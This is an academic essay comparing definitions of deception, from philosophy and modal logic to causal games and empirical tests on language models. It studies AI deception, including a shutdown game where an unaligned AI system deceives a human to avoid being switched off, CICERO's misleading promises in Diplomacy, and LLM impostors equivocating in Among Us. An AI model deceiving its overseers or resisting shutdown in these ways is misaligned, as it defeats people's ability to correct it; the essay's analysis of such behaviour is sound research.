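In *Shedding Light on Keeping People in the Dark*, Fallis (2020) argues that you keep someone in the dark about p if and only if you intentionally cause her not to have a true belief that p. He defines it by its result because he thinks Carson, Mahon and others, who define it by the means of concealing and withholding information, leave out clear cases. He also extends his definition to degrees of belief.

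On this definition, a successful lie is one way to keep someone ignorant. *Is Making People Ignorant as Bad as Deceiving Them?* gives the example of James Clapper, the US Director of National Intelligence, who denied to Congress that the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. He aimed to keep people ignorant of the surveillance by getting them to believe there was none.

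The logic of belief supports the asymmetry that Bell and Whaley found between showing the false and hiding the true. When p is true, anyone with consistent beliefs who believes ¬p also lacks the true belief that p, but a person can lack that true belief without believing ¬p.

It also makes part of the dispute verbal. Everyone can agree that the person in Chisholm and Feehan's last two rows doesn't know the truth, and that the person in the first two also has a false belief. The rest of the dispute is mostly moral. Mahon points out in *Secrets vs. Lies* that most people think keeping secrets is generally permissible and lying is generally wrong. If keeping someone ignorant were deception, everyone who keeps a password secret would be a deceiver, and "deception" would no longer mark anything that most people object to.

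### A logic of belief, intention and communication

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, translate much of this philosophy into a modal logic with three operators:

- B_a p: a believes that p;
- I_a p: a intends that p;
- C_ab p: a communicates p to b.

Belief satisfies the usual conditions, including consistency. Intention and communication must also be consistent, and both are closed under logical consequence, so someone who communicates "p and q" also communicates p. Agents are aware of what they intend and communicate, and they never communicate anything unintentionally.

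With these operators, Sakama and colleagues define honest communication and several kinds of dishonesty:

```
sincere communication:     C_ab p ∧ B_a p
lie:                       C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p
lie about truthfulness:    C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b B_a p
bullshit:                  C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p
intentional bullshit:      C_ab p ∧ ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p ∧ I_a B_b p
withholding information:   ¬C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a ¬B_b p
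```

The second formula is the traditional definition of lying. The third covers an example of Mahon's in which a crime boss tells one of his men, whom he knows to be an informant, that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss cannot intend the informant to believe this, since the informant knows it is false, but he does intend him to believe that the boss believes it.

Both formulas for lying include an intention about b's beliefs. Without that intention, only C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p would remain, which would also cover Carson's frightened witness. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and Bullshit* had used a simpler definition of this kind, in which a liar utters p knowing that p is false.

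"Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for talk that is indifferent to the truth. Its formula is the same as van Ditmarsch's condition for bluffing, but Frankfurt distinguishes bullshit from bluffing because a bluffer typically wants to convey something false. Caminada illustrates the difference between lying and bullshit with a financial adviser. If the adviser earns commission on certain products, he has a reason to make clients believe that those products are good, even when he knows they aren't. If clients pay him by the hour, he doesn't care which product they choose, as long as he seems to know what he is talking about.

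The formula captures the adviser's lack of belief but not his indifference. A quiz contestant who guesses an answer also communicates something she neither believes nor disbelieves, and she may care greatly whether it is true.

The definition of withholding has a similar problem. Sakama and colleagues follow Carson in distinguishing withholding from concealing, but their formula covers both. A magician who palms a coin believes it is in her left hand, does not communicate this, and intends the audience not to believe it. She meets all three conditions, although she is actively hiding the coin. The logic has no operator for actions other than communicating, so the formula applies equally to her and to someone who only keeps quiet.

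On the relation between presenting the false and hiding the true, however, the logic succeeds where DLM's definitions of simulation and dissimulation failed. Sakama and colleagues prove that whoever lies that p also withholds the information that ¬p. The proof compares the two formulas clause by clause:

```
C_ab p      →   ¬C_ab ¬p         (communication is consistent)
B_a ¬p      →   B_a ¬p           (the same clause in both)
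I_a B_b p   →   I_a ¬B_b ¬p      (b's beliefs are consistent)
```

The converse fails because a person can withhold something without communicating anything false. Bell and Whaley's asymmetry therefore holds here whether or not the lie works.

### Half-truths and default reasoning

A half-truth is a true statement intended to lead someone to a false conclusion. In Sakama and colleagues' example, John wants to marry Mary and tells her that he has got a permanent position at a company. He expects her to conclude that he will have a stable income. But the company is almost bankrupt, and he does not mention this. With p for "John has a permanent position" and q for "John will have a stable income", the definition is:

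```
HT_ab(p,q)  :=   C_ab p ∧ B_a p ∧ I_a B_b p     a sincerely tells b that p
               ∧ ¬B_a B_b q                     a does not think b already believes q
               ∧ B_a B_b (p → q)                a thinks b believes that p implies q
               ∧ B_a ¬q ∧ ¬C_ab ¬q              a thinks q is false and does not say so
               ∧ I_a B_b q                      a intends b to believe q
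```

The second line makes this narrower than Carson's definition of deception, because it excludes a true statement that the speaker makes only to maintain an existing false belief.

The third line is less satisfactory, because Mary presumably thinks that permanent jobs normally provide a stable income, not that every one does. This is default reasoning, in which a person draws a conclusion from what usually happens and withdraws it if she learns that the case is unusual. Caminada explains why half-truths depend on it. If someone tells you that Tweety is a bird, you will probably conclude that Tweety can fly. If Tweety is a penguin, the speaker has misled you by leaving that out. Leaving out information can cause a person to draw wrong conclusions in default reasoning, whereas in classical logic it can only cause her to miss some.

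Sakama and colleagues' logic is classical, and this undermines one of their claims. They say that a half-truth together with a further sincere statement need not amount to a half-truth, because the combined information might not lead b to q. This is how half-truths really work, but it doesn't follow from their definition. If Mary believes that p implies q, she also believes that p and r together imply q, whatever r is. The remaining clauses carry over too, so the following is valid:

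```
HT_ab(p,q) ∧ C_ab r ∧ B_a r ∧ I_a B_b r   →   HT_ab(p ∧ r, q)
```

Let r be "the company is almost bankrupt". If John also tells Mary r, and still thinks she believes that p implies q, he counts as telling her a half-truth, even though he has disclosed the fact that should stop her from being misled. He avoids this only if he thinks Mary will give up the conditional. But someone who reasons by default can keep believing that permanent jobs normally provide stable incomes and see that this one is an exception.

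Caminada's own model of half-truths avoids the problem by representing what people know as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. A person accepts an argument if she rejects everything that attacks it, and rejects it if she accepts something that attacks it. Bob knows three arguments about a bank:

1. The bank is about to fail because of its bad investments.
2. The state will save the bank, because the finance minister has promised to. (This attacks argument 1.)
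3. The state cannot afford to save the bank. (This attacks argument 2.)

Alex knows only the first argument, so he correctly believes that the bank is about to fail. Bob then tells Alex about the minister's promise. Alex knows of nothing that attacks argument 2, so he accepts it and rejects argument 1. Everything Bob said about the promise was true, but this half-truth has given Alex a false belief. If Bob also explains that the state cannot afford the rescue, Alex rejects argument 2 and again believes that the bank is about to fail.

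Sakama and colleagues also rank four kinds of dishonesty from worst to least bad: lying, bullshit, withholding information, and half-truths. They advise agents never to use one if a later one would achieve the same objective. They consider half-truths the least bad because the speaker at least says something she believes. But by their own theorem, telling a half-truth always involves withholding information, since whoever uses p to suggest q also withholds ¬q. They therefore rank withholding the truth while planting a false belief as better than only withholding the truth. *The morality of deception* defends almost the opposite view, that there is a "large and principled break" between misleading someone and not revealing something. It also finds no good argument that outright lying is worse than deceiving by implication.

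### From dishonesty to deception

None of these definitions requires the addressee to believe anything, so they describe attempts. To describe success, Sakama and colleagues informally add a causal operator, where p ⇒ q means that q is a consequence of p. It implies that both p and q are true. They then define four kinds of deception, with LIE, I-BS and WI for lying, intentional bullshit and withholding:

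```
by lying:          LIE_ab(p)   ⇒  B_b p
by bullshitting:   I-BS_ab(p)  ⇒  B_b p
by withholding:    WI_ab(p)    ⇒  B_b ¬p
by half-truth:     HT_ab(p,q)  ⇒  B_b q
```

The formulas deliberately place no condition on what b believed beforehand, because a lie can also cause someone to keep a belief they already hold. Their causal operator improves on an earlier definition by Barry O'Neill, which requires only that a intends b to believe p, a believes ¬p, and b believes p. Sakama and colleagues object that a would then deceive b even if b's belief had nothing to do with anything a did.

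But the four formulas omit the condition that b's belief is false. Sakama and colleagues begin the same discussion by defining deception as causing a false belief, yet Sartre's prisoner would satisfy the first formula if the jailers believed him because of what he said, even though their belief would be true. The formulas are easy to repair by adding that p is false in the first two cases and true in the third, and that q is false in the fourth.

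The formula for withholding requires b to believe ¬p, not just to lack the belief that p, so it is consistent with Mahon's view that keeping someone ignorant is not deception. However, the only intention in Sakama and colleagues' definition of withholding is that b should not believe p. Suppose a doctor says nothing about a diagnosis because she wants her patient to remain undecided, and the patient concludes that he is healthy. The formula counts this as deception, although the doctor never intended him to have a false belief. Sakama and colleagues also define withholding "with an objective", which includes the intention that b should come to believe a particular sentence. Using that version, with ¬p as the objective, would restore the condition on intention.

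Sakama and colleagues state that they do not model how communication changes the hearer's beliefs, and suggest that a temporal or dynamic logic would suit that purpose better. In van Ditmarsch's logic, we can calculate from the addressee's prior beliefs whether a lie that the coin is heads up will convince her. With the causal operator, the modeller has to stipulate whether the lie causes the belief. But Sakama and colleagues also include an operator I_a for the speaker's intentions, which van Ditmarsch's updates leave out.

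Communication in this logic means any method of informing someone, "be it linguistically or not", so it covers pictures and gestures. It also covers the fake pass, if a pass can inform the audience of something. The magician communicates that the coin is in her right hand, believes that it is not, and intends the audience to believe that it is. This meets the logic's three conditions for a lie, so the French Drop counts as one, although the traditional definition that the logic is meant to formalise requires a statement.

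An older approach avoids this by leaving the means open. Sakama and colleagues report that Firozabadi and colleagues, who were studying fraud, used an operator E_a for "a brings it about that". One of their two formulas for a deceptive action is:

```
¬B_a p ∧ E_a B_b p
```

If we add that p is false and that a acts intentionally, this is very close to Carson's definition. It applies equally to a lie, a forged document and a fake pass, but it describes all three only by the belief they produce.

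Sakama and colleagues' logic treats every means of deception as communication, which also makes some performances impossible to describe. Suppose a magician says "the coin is still in my left hand" while she makes it appear to pass to her right. In this logic, she communicates both that the coin is in her left hand and that it is not, which the consistency condition forbids. DLM could represent what the audience hears as a change in their beliefs and what they see as a change in their observations. Sakama and colleagues' logic represents both as messages and has no way to represent what the audience seems to see.

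## Belief-based definitions for artificial agents

The philosophical definition of deception applies to someone who has beliefs and intentions, and people disagree about whether software has either. AI researchers have mostly kept the idea that deception works by giving someone a false belief. Some define belief and intention by how an agent behaves, and others drop intention altogether.

### Believing as acting

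Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, start from Carson's definition and look for behavioural tests for its parts. A structural causal game is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. The variables are features of the environment, the agents' decisions and the agents' payoffs. The arrows show what affects what, and what each agent observes before she decides. Within such a game:

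- An agent **believes** φ if she acts as though she knew that φ was true, and would have acted differently had she known that φ was false.
- An agent **intends** to influence something if that was her reason for deciding as she did. Had the effect already been guaranteed, she would have decided differently. Of the outcomes she could bring about, she intends the best one.
- Agent a **deceives** b about φ if a intends to bring about b's decision, b believes φ, φ is false, and a does not believe φ.

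Their main example is a war game. The performer is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. She knows which, but the addressee does not. The performer defends or retreats, and the addressee sees her choice before deciding whether to attack. The addressee gets 1 for attacking a weak performer or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. The performer gets 2 if the addressee does not attack, plus 1 if she defends when strong or retreats when weak.

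Suppose the addressee attacks only if the performer retreats. The performer's payoffs are then:

| | Defends, no attack | Retreats, attack |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 2 + 1 = 3 | 0 |
| Weak | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

She does better by defending in both cases, so she always defends, and the addressee learns nothing from seeing her do it. The addressee gets 0.9 on average from sparing her and only 0.1 from attacking, so it never attacks. Neither side can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

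If the performer is weak, all the conditions for deception hold. The addressee spares her, as he would if he knew she was strong, but he would have attacked had he known she was weak, so he falsely believes that she is strong. The performer defends to prevent an attack. If the addressee had been certain not to attack, she would have retreated and collected 3. She does not believe that she is strong, because she would defend whether she was strong or weak.

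The last step is odd because the performer can see whether she is strong, yet on the behavioural definition she has no belief about her own strength if she always defends. She meets Carson's condition that a deceiver does not believe the falsehood, but not the traditional condition that a deceiver believes it to be false.

Defending only keeps the addressee from finding out that the performer is weak. It does not give him his belief either, because with no signal he would still spare her, as 0.9 is more than 0.1. Carson's definition allows for this, since it covers causing someone to go on believing something false.

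Ward and colleagues use two more examples to show that their definition excludes honest mistakes. In one, a tennis umpire whose view of the ball is 99% accurate wrongly calls it in. He intends the player to act on his call, and she forms a false belief, but he believes the same thing himself. In the other, a submarine honestly reports the location of a minefield to a second submarine, but noise garbles the message. The sender intends to influence the second submarine's decision but does not intend the false belief that results.

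The formal conditions, however, refer only to the decision the performer intends, not the belief. They exclude the submarine because the noise led to a decision the sender did not want. The definition can misclassify an honest speaker who gets the decision she wants. Suppose a forecaster who wants her friend to take an umbrella tells him, accurately, that there is a 30% chance of rain. He takes it, and the day stays dry.

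By the published conditions, the forecaster deceived the friend. He acted as though he knew it would rain, and he would have left the umbrella at home if he had known it would not. So he believed that it would rain, and this belief was false. The forecaster spoke to get him to take the umbrella, and would have kept quiet if he had already packed it. She did not believe that it would rain, because if she had known it would, she would have said so instead of giving a probability.

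One problem with defining belief by behaviour is that people often act on possibilities they consider unlikely. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than a continuous measure, and that behaviour may not be enough to identify an agent's beliefs and intentions. They use the behavioural definition because they think the propositions agents act on are what matter when agents have incentives to influence each other's behaviour.

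It follows that nobody can deceive an addressee who has no decision to make. An audience that only watches the French Drop has no beliefs about the coin in this sense, so to deceive anyone the magician would have to ask someone to point to a hand. A lie also would not deceive a dying man who can no longer act on it, even if he firmly believed it in the ordinary sense.

### Seeing to it that someone believes

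Other researchers keep belief as a basic operator and focus on how one person causes another to believe something. In their logic of dishonesty, Sakama and colleagues used an informal causal operator to connect lies to the beliefs they produce. In *Deception in Epistemic Causal Logic*, Sakama (2021) makes causal relations between a speaker's utterance and a hearer's beliefs part of the formal logic. He distinguishes deception by lying, bluffing, truthful telling and omission, in which the speaker says nothing.

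Each belief has a time attached, so a formula can refer to what the hearer believed before the utterance as well as after it, which DLM's formulas cannot do. Sakama treats intention as an addition, so intentional deception is a special case. He also covers self-deception and indirect deception, in which false information passes from person to person. Someone in the middle of such a chain may sincerely repeat what she has heard, and intention then helps to identify the deceiver.

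Bonnet, Leturc and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing Choices by Changing Beliefs*, use an operator for "seeing to it that" something is the case. It resembles the operator "brings it about that" from the earlier work on fraud, but has a precise meaning. An agent deliberately sees to it that φ if her choice guarantees φ whatever everyone else does, and φ was not inevitable. In slightly simplified notation, their definitions are:

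```
Persuades(a,b,φ)  :=  K_a [a sees to it] X B_b φ
Deceives(a,b,φ)   :=  Persuades(a,b,φ) ∧ B_a X ¬φ
```

X means "after the next step", and K_a means that a knows something given the choice she has made. So a persuades b that φ if she knowingly sees to it that b will believe φ. She deceives b if she also believes that φ will be false.

Persuasion in this sense includes maintaining a belief that b already has. But the belief must not have been inevitable, so a parent who eats the biscuits left out for Santa Claus persuades the child only if the child might otherwise have stopped believing in him.

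In the paper's example, John has back pain and a bot on a medical website recommends a drug, saying that it is not addictive even though the bot knows that it is. John buys the drug and takes it until his wife Ann learns of the danger and removes the pills. The bot influences what John does by changing his beliefs, whereas Ann does so by taking away one of his options, which Bonnet and colleagues call *regimentation*. From assumptions about what everyone knows, they derive that the bot deceives John and that Ann then stops him from taking the drug.

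The definition does not require φ to be false. If the bot were wrong about the drug and the drug was harmless, the bot would still have deceived John, even though the belief it gave him was true. But the bot has to know that its message will work. If a con artist's trick fools most people but he isn't sure it will fool a particular victim, then by this definition he does not deceive that victim, even if the trick works.

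Bonnet and colleagues' formula covers deception by telling the truth, although they write that they do not explicitly model it. It does so because it refers to the belief that agent a brings about, not to what she says. The vegetarian who ate the ham sandwich can see to it that his accuser believes he did not eat it, and he believes that his accuser's belief is false. For the same reason, the formula applies to a fake pass as easily as to a lie.

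The logic also distinguishes deception by its expected consequences. Deception is malevolent if a believes that things will go badly for b if b believes φ, and benevolent if she believes they will go well. It is reckless if she knows neither. The "if" in "if b believes φ" is a material conditional, so the whole conditional is true whenever things will go badly for b, whatever b believes. A doctor who tells a dying patient a comforting lie therefore counts as malevolent if she is certain that things will end badly for him anyway. The definition needs to include a comparison with what would happen to him without the false belief.

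This logic does better than DLM in one respect, because its agents never end up in the empty belief state. An agent believes whatever holds in the histories she finds plausible. If an action rules out all of these, every history still compatible with her knowledge becomes plausible again. An agent who discovers that she was wrong may therefore lose many of her beliefs at once.

*A Deliberate BIAT Logic for Modeling Manipulations* uses a related operator to define a narrower idea, manipulation, as deliberately using a victim as an instrument while concealing this from them. Its logic can also express deception.

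### Agents that model the addressee's mind

None of these definitions specifies how a deceiver decides what to say. In *Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems*, Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues (2019) build agents that decide what to say using a *theory of mind*, a model of what another agent believes and how she reasons. The paper defines deception as an intention to make someone believe what the deceiver thinks is false, in pursuit of some further goal. The deception succeeds if the addressee reaches the belief the deceiver wants.

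They call the deceiver Donald and the addressee Ivan. Suppose Donald is selling a car, and Ivan asks whether it has a new engine. It does not, and Donald believes the car is unreliable. He wants Ivan to believe it is reliable, and he knows Ivan thinks a car with a new engine is reliable.

Donald simulates the effect of each possible answer. If Ivan believes him, saying that the engine is old will not lead Ivan to conclude that the car is reliable, but saying that it is new will. Donald then estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him (0.4), his skill at reading that trust (0.8) and his confidence in his model of Ivan (0.8), which gives about 0.26.

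What happens next depends on the agents' profiles. A cautious Donald lies only if his estimate is at least 0.75, and a reckless one if it is at least 0.25. A sceptical Ivan believes an answer only if his trust is at least 0.75, and otherwise believes the opposite. (For a credulous Ivan, 0.25 is enough.) With a sceptical Ivan, the outcomes are:

| | Cautious Donald | Reckless Donald |
|---|---|---|
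| Says that the engine is | Old, which is true | New, which is false |
| Ivan believes that it is | New | Old |
| Ivan concludes that the car is reliable | Yes | No |

The lie fails, but the honest answer misleads Ivan. Sarkadi and colleagues call the honest case "unintended deception". It meets their definition of success, because Ivan reaches the false conclusion that Donald wanted him to, but not their definition of deception, because Donald had decided not to deceive him.

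The result depends on the rule that Ivan believes the opposite of what an untrustworthy speaker says. This is a strange way to be sceptical, since few buyers would conclude that an engine is new because a dishonest seller admits that it is old. Van Ditmarsch's sceptic, who ignores an announcement that contradicts what she believes, behaves more like a careful person.

Donald's estimate of his chances is the product of three numbers, one of which is Ivan's trust. None of them is greater than 1, so the estimate can never exceed Ivan's trust. A cautious Donald therefore lies only when Ivan's trust is at least 0.75, and then even a sceptical Ivan believes him. A reckless Donald lies only when it is at least 0.25, which is enough for a credulous Ivan to believe him. So in this model a lie can fail only when the deceiver is reckless and the addressee is sceptical.

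Sarkadi and colleagues implemented the model in Jason, a programming language for software agents. Jason automatically labels each belief with its source. If an agent's belief that a car is safe is labelled as coming from the seller, the agent can infer that the seller believes it too. Accessible worlds alone do not record who told an agent what.

The deceiver must have a model of the addressee's mind, since otherwise he could not reason about how to mislead her. This requirement excludes false beliefs caused by random behaviour. It also excludes systems that have learned which outputs get results without representing anyone's beliefs. Researchers who define deception by its effects are mainly concerned with such systems.

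### Definitions without intention

A functional definition of deception is based on what a signal does, regardless of what the sender had in mind. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli gave a mathematical version in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), before their work on belief and intention. They define when an agent has an incentive to deceive, using a game in which a human must decide whether to shut down an AI system.

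The system is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences, and the human cannot see which it is. It gains 10 if it stays on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. An aligned system also gains 1 by helping people and loses 1 by not helping. These last two payoffs are reversed for an unaligned system. The human gains 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one. In equilibrium, the system always helps, and the human would shut it down only if it did not help.

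The system has an incentive to deceive the human because three things are true:

- The system's policy influences the human's decision.
- It would have no incentive to influence that decision if the human could see whether it was aligned.
- The human decides differently from how she would if she could see this.

An unaligned system that helps gets −1 + 10 = 9, while one that doesn't gets 1 − 10 = −9. The human gets 0 on average but would get 1 if she could see what kind of system she had.

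This definition covers systems that mislead people as a side effect of pursuing something else, and systems that deny people information the systems themselves lack. But it also covers honest error. Suppose both submarines want to avoid the mines, and the noise is mild enough that the receiver does best by following the message. The sender's report influences the receiver's course, but would not if the receiver could see the mines. Because of the noise, the receiver sometimes takes a different course than it would if it could see them. All three conditions hold, so by this definition the honest sender has an incentive to deceive.

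Ward and colleagues also prove that nobody can have an incentive to deceive an agent about a variable she observes. As in the "sees whether" logics, observation in these games is always accurate, so a misleading appearance must be represented by a separate variable. The umpire in the later paper accurately observes how the ball looks to him, but 1% of the time this differs from where the ball landed. A modeller could represent a fake pass in the same way, with one variable for the coin's position and another for its apparent position.

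*AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions* (Park et al., 2023) defines deception less formally, as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" to achieve some outcome other than saying what is true. The definition requires a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and results from optimising for something other than truth. The system need not literally have beliefs or goals.

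One of their cases is CICERO, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that it was ready to attack. Another case is AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, which learned to send troops to one area as a distraction. The definition applies both to CICERO's statements and to AlphaStar's misleading troop movements, which involved no statements.

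Requiring a pattern excludes one-off mistakes but not systematic ones. Park and colleagues count it as deception when a language model repeats common misconceptions from its training text, such as the claim that cracking your knuckles may cause arthritis. The model regularly produces false beliefs because its training rewarded imitation rather than truth. But they also propose asking whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human, and someone who sincerely repeats what everyone around her says about knuckles is mistaken rather than deceptive. They also cite a finding that models give more such answers to users who seem less educated. This makes a stronger case for deception, since ordinary ignorance would not vary with the listener.

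Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, borrow from research on animal signals. A signaller sends a signal, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

- the receiver's action benefits the signaller, or could do so;
- the action is rational given the receiver's belief;
- that belief does not match the signaller's own, whether or not it is false.

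The condition that the signaller benefits separates deception from many harmless errors, and the last condition excludes the mistaken umpire. However, the last condition requires the signaller to have a belief, although the definition is meant to avoid assumptions about the system's mind. The definition also can count a receiver with a true belief as deceived. For deception that continues over many steps, Chen and colleagues instead compare the receiver's beliefs with the facts.

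An honest misunderstanding can satisfy all three conditions. Suppose Steffi is selling tickets for a talk called "Lewis and the Christians", and Paul buys one because he expects to hear about C. S. Lewis. Steffi gains from the sale, Paul acts rationally on what he believes, and his belief differs from hers. Under this definition she has deceived him, although she never noticed that the title was ambiguous.

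Chen and colleagues add further tests to distinguish deception from hallucination, where a model generates false or unsupported content. A made-up reference is an error, not deception, if the model lacks the real one, even if it happens to please the user. It becomes deception if the model is more likely to produce such content when it benefits from doing so, repeats this in similar situations, and thereby changes what people believe and do.

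Under these tests, a single sale by Steffi would not count as deception, but the tests are not part of the formal definition. If she reused the title every year because it sold well, still without knowing why, it would count as deception even under the tests. A biologist can accept this result, since a mantis that looks like a stick need not know why its prey comes close. For people, the same result removes the difference between deceiving someone and profiting from a misunderstanding.

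### Language models playing Among Us

Researchers running experiments need a definition they can apply to thousands of remarks. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, had language models play a text version of Among Us. Most players are crewmates, who have tasks to complete. The others are impostors, who secretly kill crewmates. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk and then vote on whom to eject.

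They ran 1,100 games, 100 in each of 11 configurations, with between four and eight players. Every player was a copy of Llama 3.2, a model from 2024, so the results may not hold for current systems. Another model, Gemini, sorted the deceptive remarks into three categories:

| Category | Definition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Vague or noncommittal language that misleads while being technically true | 91.2% |
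| Falsification | Stating something known to be false | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Leaving out relevant facts without saying anything false | 0.7% |

The remaining 6% were missing or impossible to classify. On a sample of 50 remarks, Gemini agreed with human coders 86% of the time, while two human coders agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Deception did not reliably help players win. The mix of categories did not differ significantly between games won and lost, and the number of remarks in each category did not predict the winner. Equivocation was more common in games with more ejections, with a correlation of about 0.56. Milkowski and Weninger interpret this as a response to growing suspicion. The correlation may also partly reflect longer games, which give players more chances to speak.

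They attribute the shortage of outright lies to the models' training, which penalises obvious falsehoods more than vagueness. Their own analysis of the dialogue suggests another explanation, which is that the players made few assertions and a lie requires one. About 98% of all remarks were directives, such as "Let's all check Electrical next", and even among impostors only 1.7% were assertions. A directive can still mislead, for example by sending the crew away from a body.

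The categories describe wording, which is a poor guide to whether anyone is deceiving. One example of equivocation is a player saying that he was near Storage but didn't really see what happened. An impostor who says this may be evading, but it may also be exactly what a crewmate saw. The study also did not measure whether a remark gave anyone a false belief, which every definition of successful deception in this tradition requires in some form.

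The game is well suited to measuring this because each crewmate's vote is a decision. Researchers could replay a meeting twice, once after telling a voter that the player Red is innocent and once after telling her that Red is an impostor. Under Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition, she believed that Red was innocent if only the second message changes her vote. Another replay without Red's remarks would test whether they affected her vote.

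## The same cases under each definition

The definitions differ on whether a remark in Among Us or a fake pass with a coin counts as deception, but so far each has come with its own examples. Applying them all to the same coin cases makes it easier to see where they differ.

In every case the performer, a, has a coin in one of her hands. The addressee, b, points to a hand and wins a euro if the coin is there. The performer gets a euro if b is wrong, but b doesn't know this. In two cases, the honest mistake and the absent-minded performer, they are instead partners and share b's winnings. Speaking or doing a trick takes the performer a little effort. The cases include a bet because two of the definitions apply only to an addressee who makes a decision.

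The five definitions, in brief:

- **Performed tell- or show-**: a carries out one of DLM's two untruthful actions. Neither can fail, so there is no separate test of success.
- **Dis**: without its redundant or impossible clauses, this means that a observes where the coin is and b observes that it is not there.
- **Philosophical**: a intentionally causes b to believe, or go on believing, a falsehood that a does not believe.
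- **Causal-game**: a intends to bring about b's decision, b acts as though she knew the falsehood to be true, and a does not.
- **Functional**, from the 2025 survey *AI Deception*: b acts rationally on a belief that differs from a's, and a gains or could gain from it.

| Case | Performed tell- or show- | Dis | Philosophical | Causal-game | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A believed lie | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
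| A lie that happens to be true | Yes | No | No | No | If a gains |
| A disbelieved lie | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The fake pass | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Palming that leaves b with no view | No | No | No | If b guesses wrong | Unclear |
| A viewer who sees the illusion but isn't fooled | Cannot arise | Yes | No | No | No |
| A misleading true statement | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An honest mistake | No | No | No | No | No |
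| A performer who sees the coin but doesn't register where it is | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Silence that leaves an error uncorrected | No | If b's error is visual | Disputed | If a would otherwise have spoken | Yes |

The definitions agree only on the fake pass and the honest mistake. Dis excludes even an ordinary lie that b believes, because b has only heard where the coin is and observes nothing about either hand.

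### Lies that go wrong

Suppose a thinks the coin is in her left hand and says "right", but she has mixed up her hands and the coin is in her right. This is still a tell-, which requires only that a believes her words are false. Icard and Fervari call such lies "subjective" and lies that are actually false "objective". On the philosophical and causal-game definitions, b is not deceived about the coin, because b's belief about it is true. Some people would not even call a's statement a lie. Van Ditmarsch remarks that a speaker who later learns that her statement was true can say, with some justification, "Ah, so I was not really lying."

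Under the functional definition, whether a case is deception depends on who gains. In the bet, b points to the correct hand and a gets nothing, so it is not deception, unless "potential" gain includes what a would have won if she had been right about the coin. In Sartre's story, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts it, the guards find the prisoner's comrade exactly where the prisoner said, and then release the prisoner. He still deceived them under the functional definition, because they acted rationally on a belief that differed from his and he benefited.

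If b already believes that the coin is in the left hand and ignores the lie, the lie is a failed attempt to deceive under the philosophical, causal-game and functional definitions. In DLM, a has performed a tell- and b ends in the empty belief state. Requiring b's beliefs to stay consistent would change DLM's verdict to "no", but DLM still could not describe someone who hears a lie, rejects it and keeps her earlier beliefs.

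### What the addressee sees and believes

Although DLM separates observation from belief, its untruthful actions don't cover anyone who sees something false without believing it, a case the belief-based definitions miss. A show- always makes b believe the false thing she is shown. A tell- that leaves her beliefs consistent always gives her the false belief that a believes what a said.

The philosophical definition and DLM's performed actions give opposite results in four cases: the true lie, the disbelieved lie, the misleading truth and the absent-minded performer. None of these differences depends on what b sees.

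The case of a viewer who sees the illusion without being fooled should have separated deception from misdirection. The coin seems to her to cross to the right hand, but she believes it is still in the left, points there and wins. She is not deceived about the coin, but she is misdirected in Icard and Fervari's broad sense, since she has a wrong observation. DLM's show- cannot produce this case because it would also convince her that the coin had crossed.

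DLM's action types give every agent except the performer the same arrows, so an accomplice who helped plan the trick would also come to believe that the coin has crossed. Icard and Fervari suggest that future work could model accomplices with private announcements.

Dis applies to the viewer who isn't fooled, and it is the only one of the five definitions under which sight alone can mislead someone. However, its result would be the same if a badly placed mirror had caused the illusion and agent a had done nothing.

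**Palming and guessing.** Suppose a closes both hands before b can see where the coin went. It is in the left hand, but b has no opinion and has to guess. There is no tell- or show-, and Dis does not apply because b observes nothing. Carson's definition excludes this case because b has no false belief. Chisholm and Feehan would count it as deception because a has prevented b from gaining a true belief.

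Under the causal-game definition, whether a deceives b depends on which hand b happens to guess. Suppose the coin is in the left hand and b points to the right. She acts as though she knew the coin was in the right hand, and she would have pointed to the left had she known it was not. Ward and colleagues require nothing more for belief, so her guess counts as a false belief. The other conditions also hold. Hiding the coin is worth fifty cents to a on average, because b would have won for certain had she seen it, and a would not have hidden it if b had been bound to point to the wrong hand. By the same behavioural test, a does not believe that the coin is in the right hand, since she would have hidden it whichever hand it was in. So a has deceived b. If b had guessed the left hand, her "belief" would have been true and a would not have deceived her.

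The functional definition compares b's belief with a's, but b has no opinion. If beliefs are degrees of confidence, b's fifty per cent confidence differs from a's certainty, and the palming probably counts as deception. *AI Deception* does not specify how to treat someone with no opinion.

### What the performer sees and believes

The definitions differ more over the performer. DLM's two untruthful actions put quite different conditions on her:

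| | What she tells or shows must be false | She must observe that it is false | She must believe that it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| tell- | No | No | Yes |
| show- | Yes | Yes | No |

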